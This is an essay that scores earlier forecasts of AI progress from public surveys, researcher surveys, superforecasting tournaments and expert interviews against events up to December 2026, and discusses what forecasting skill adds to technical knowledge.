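### Forecasts for 2026

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, and GovAI pooled the answers using the method that Grace and colleagues use for researchers. The public's pooled forecast was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2016 had forecast a 50% chance by 2061.

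The survey gave an example of what HLMI would do: ask the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent asks. Chatbots now do this easily. The Remote Labor Index is a harder test because it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for the company's best public model.

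The professionals still did better on the other 59% of projects. But the 2018 definition only required machines to beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and most adults could not produce an architectural drawing or an animated video that a client would pay for. So AI may already meet the public's standard, or come close to it, for work done on a computer. It does not meet the standard for physical work such as cleaning, cooking, nursing and building, which is also economically relevant. No company has shown robots that do most of these tasks better than an ordinary person.

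AI also falls short of the stricter definitions in other surveys. The definition given to researchers in 2023 covers every task, so today's systems again fail on physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work but requires the performance of a 90th-percentile professional, and AI's score of 41.3% on freelance projects is well below that.

None of the 80 AAAI Fellows who answered Etzioni's poll in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. Superintelligence means being much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and AI has not reached that level, though it has come closest in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026),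 on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a paper a month later by its model Claude that settles this problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

Events so far are consistent with the Fellows' forecasts, but they are also consistent with a forecast of superintelligence in 2027. Two-thirds of the Fellows said superintelligence would take more than 25 years, which nobody can confirm before 2041.

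### What a missed date shows

A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 50%, because someone who gives many such forecasts should expect half of the events not to happen. It can still favour one forecast over another. The 2016 researchers' pooled forecast for HLMI reached 10% in 2025, so they gave roughly a 90% chance that it would not exist by 2026, while the public gave 50%. The ratio of the two is:

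0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8

Someone who thought both forecasts equally credible in 2018 should now give the researchers' forecast about 64% credence and the public's 36%. This modest change should be even smaller, because the researchers read a stricter definition and would presumably have given a higher probability if they had read the public's.

If HLMI had arrived this year, the ratio would have been 5 to 1 in the public's favour (0.50 / 0.10). Even then, the public might only have been lucky. A person who says every year that human-level AI is ten years away will eventually be right, and few members of the public can have known about large language models in 2018, when companies were just beginning to build them.

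It is also too soon to know which group's date was closer. The public's 2018 forecast was 2026 and the researchers' 2016 forecast was 2061, so the public's will be closer if HLMI arrives before the middle of 2043, though it could still be off by up to 17 years. The public's date would be closer if HLMI arrived in 2033, the AI safety leaders' median forecast, but not if it arrived in 2047, the median from another survey of researchers.

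### Milestones that researchers predicted

Forecasts of smaller steps are a better test because there are more of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey of researchers, noted that many of its milestones were forecast to arrive within a decade, so comparing those forecasts with events would show how reliable individual experts were.

Levermore (2023) scored the researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, after six and a half years. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

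Brier score = (1/N) Σ(p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore estimates that they had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and ten were. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or to become feasible 1.5 times as fast. Randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31, so they also had some idea of which tasks would become feasible first.

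The researchers who answered the same questions in the summer of 2022 did much worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared both sets of answers with events up to about a year later. Nine of the milestones had come earlier than the 2022 group expected, and none had come later. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those five to take four to ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. The typical researcher expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

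Alexander suspects that many respondents give a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, regardless of when they are asked. If they always answer "six years" for a problem that seems hard but not impossible, their forecast of an event that happens in 2022 will be accurate when made in 2016 but six years off when made in 2022. His comparison partly supports this. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

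This weakens the case that the 2016 group was skilled at forecasting, since good timing may partly explain its success. The poker answers also suggest that many published researchers had not followed advances outside their own specialty.

By 2023 the researchers had seen ChatGPT, and they moved many of their forecasts earlier. Some of that survey's milestones can now be checked. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year.

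| Milestone from the 2023 survey | Even odds by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a set of specifications | 2028 | Almost certainly met |
| Download an open language model and improve it by further training | 2028 | Almost certainly met |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not met |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Close, and possibly met |
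| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Met |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met |

The first two forecasts were about right or slightly late, judging by coding agents, which now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The mathematical forecasts were late by about two decades. Researchers had put publishable theorems at 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 group's date for this milestone was later, and less accurate, than the 2022 one, although the three surveys' dates were not all calculated in the same way.

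LEAP's experts also forecast the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. The top quarter of experts gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. The event happened about a year after they answered. Both groups were experts, so a difference in credentials can't explain why one was so much closer.

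### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers' forecasts alone can show whether knowledgeable people were right, but not whether they did better than others. The Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison possible with a tournament it ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and the institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the institute published in September 2025, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year.

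Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. Three of these tests were MATH, which consists of competition math problems, MMLU, which has exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. The fourth question was about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

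| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended heavily on how fast language models improved, so the combined ratio is probably nearer to 3 than to the roughly 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios as if the outcomes were independent.

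The experts came closer because they expected progress sooner. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, written before the results were known, says that the AI specialists generally gave earlier dates for AI capabilities than other participants did. In this tournament, knowing more about AI went with expecting those capabilities sooner.

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst of the tournament's groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters tended to expect little change, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where change was slow. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Superforecasters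 were also closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

Educated members of the public did far worse than either group. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them in about the bottom 3% of participants. This is good evidence that knowledge or forecasting skill helps in general. It is weaker evidence about AI because the score also covers weapons and energy. It also doesn't show that the public expected AI too soon. Todd's comparison of more recent forecasts suggests the opposite.

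Neither experts nor superforecasters, taken individually, beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

### Accuracy now and beliefs about the long run

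So far there is little evidence that the people who did best on these questions are also better at judging how far away superhuman AI is. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* directly compared forecasters' accuracy with their AI timelines. Most of the 421 forecasters followed an AI newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in the field, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Around the start of 2025, they predicted the best scores AI would reach on five tests by the end of the year.

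The forecasters' median predictions were good. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. They guessed too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88%, against 80.9%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against 82%). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to reach $16 billion but which reached $30.4 billion.

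People who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later were about equally accurate on the five tests. Those with later dates did slightly better, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). Epoch AI suggests that accuracy on tests might not separate the two groups because someone can predict rapidly rising scores and still expect HLMI to take decades, if they doubt that the tests measure what matters for real work.

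The forecasters were self-selected enthusiasts, most of them early in their careers, and on the whole they predicted a year of AI progress well. This is evidence against the idea that people with very short timelines are simply ignorant of the technology.

A clearer test of long-run beliefs will come in 2030. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91), which is almost no evidence. Only five AI specialists answered the question, so their 9% could have been quite different with another five.

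### What the interviewed researchers predicted

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who named milestones that would show AI research was close to being automated. AI has since passed some of them, according to Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026).

One prediction was top performance at the Mathematical Olympiad. Field counts this as happening after the interviews, but AI had reached gold-medal level in July 2025, shortly before they began. A year later, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, as the news agency AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Whether the interviewees foresaw anything depends on which result they meant.

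Field also points to systems that do research by themselves. Sakana built an "AI Scientist" whose papers passed peer review at workshops, which have a lower standard than the main conferences. Karpathy built an agent that repeatedly changes a model's code, trains the model, and decides whether to keep the change. Of the 21 interviewees with a clear view, 12 expected present trends to continue until AI could match human researchers. These systems fit that expectation but don't confirm it, because an agent that improves a small model step by step is still far from one that decides what a lab should work on.

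The sceptics among them had said that AI would need a breakthrough in creativity or in telling true hypotheses from false ones. The mathematical results of 2026 are some evidence against this, because nobody had been able to find those proofs before. But the sceptics' prediction remains open, because a computer can check a proof, and they were most doubtful about ideas whose value becomes clear only years later.

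Predictions about secrecy have partly come true. As many interviewees expected, the leading labs now have stronger models than the ones they sell. Some also worried that governments would restrict access, and the US government later temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Field does not list every prediction with its outcome, so these selected successes can't show how often the interviewees were right or whether lab researchers predicted better than academics.

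### What forecasting skill adds to technical knowledge

Technical knowledge and forecasting skill are different. An engineer may know why a model fails at a task without knowing how long the failure will last. Forecasting skill consists largely of looking up how often similar things have happened, giving probabilities that match how often one is right, and changing them when news arrives. Murphy and colleagues explain that the institute's superforecasters include people who ranked in the most accurate 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects.

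A contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began in 2021 suggests that forecasting skill doesn't automatically extend to AI. Forecasters predicted AI systems' scores on MATH and other tests. According to Sarma and colleagues, the best-calibrated predictions came from Steinhardt himself and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, while professional superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead states that experts in the contest underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two accounts may use "experts" for different people, but they agree that nearly everyone underestimated progress.

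Superforecasters can also expect faster progress than other groups, at least on a subject they know well. LEAP asked when AI would beat a benchmark set by superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stresses that many of them thought the benchmark favoured machines, because it contains many questions about weather, sport and finance and gives AI systems repeated attempts. They gave an early date because they had a specialist's knowledge of how the test worked, but they doubted that passing it would mean much.

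Forecasting skill is most useful for turning knowledge into a probability. A specialist can tell which trends matter and whether AI systems are close to the maximum score on a test. A skilled forecaster is more likely to ask how often such trends have continued, and to avoid the researchers' mistake of estimating the same number of years remaining in 2022 as in 2016. But without the specialist's knowledge, the forecaster may compare AI with technologies that improve much more slowly, as the superforecasters of 2022 seem to have done. Someone with both abilities and a record of many scored forecasts about AI is a much better guide to timelines than someone with only a degree, a job at a lab or a good record of forecasting elections.
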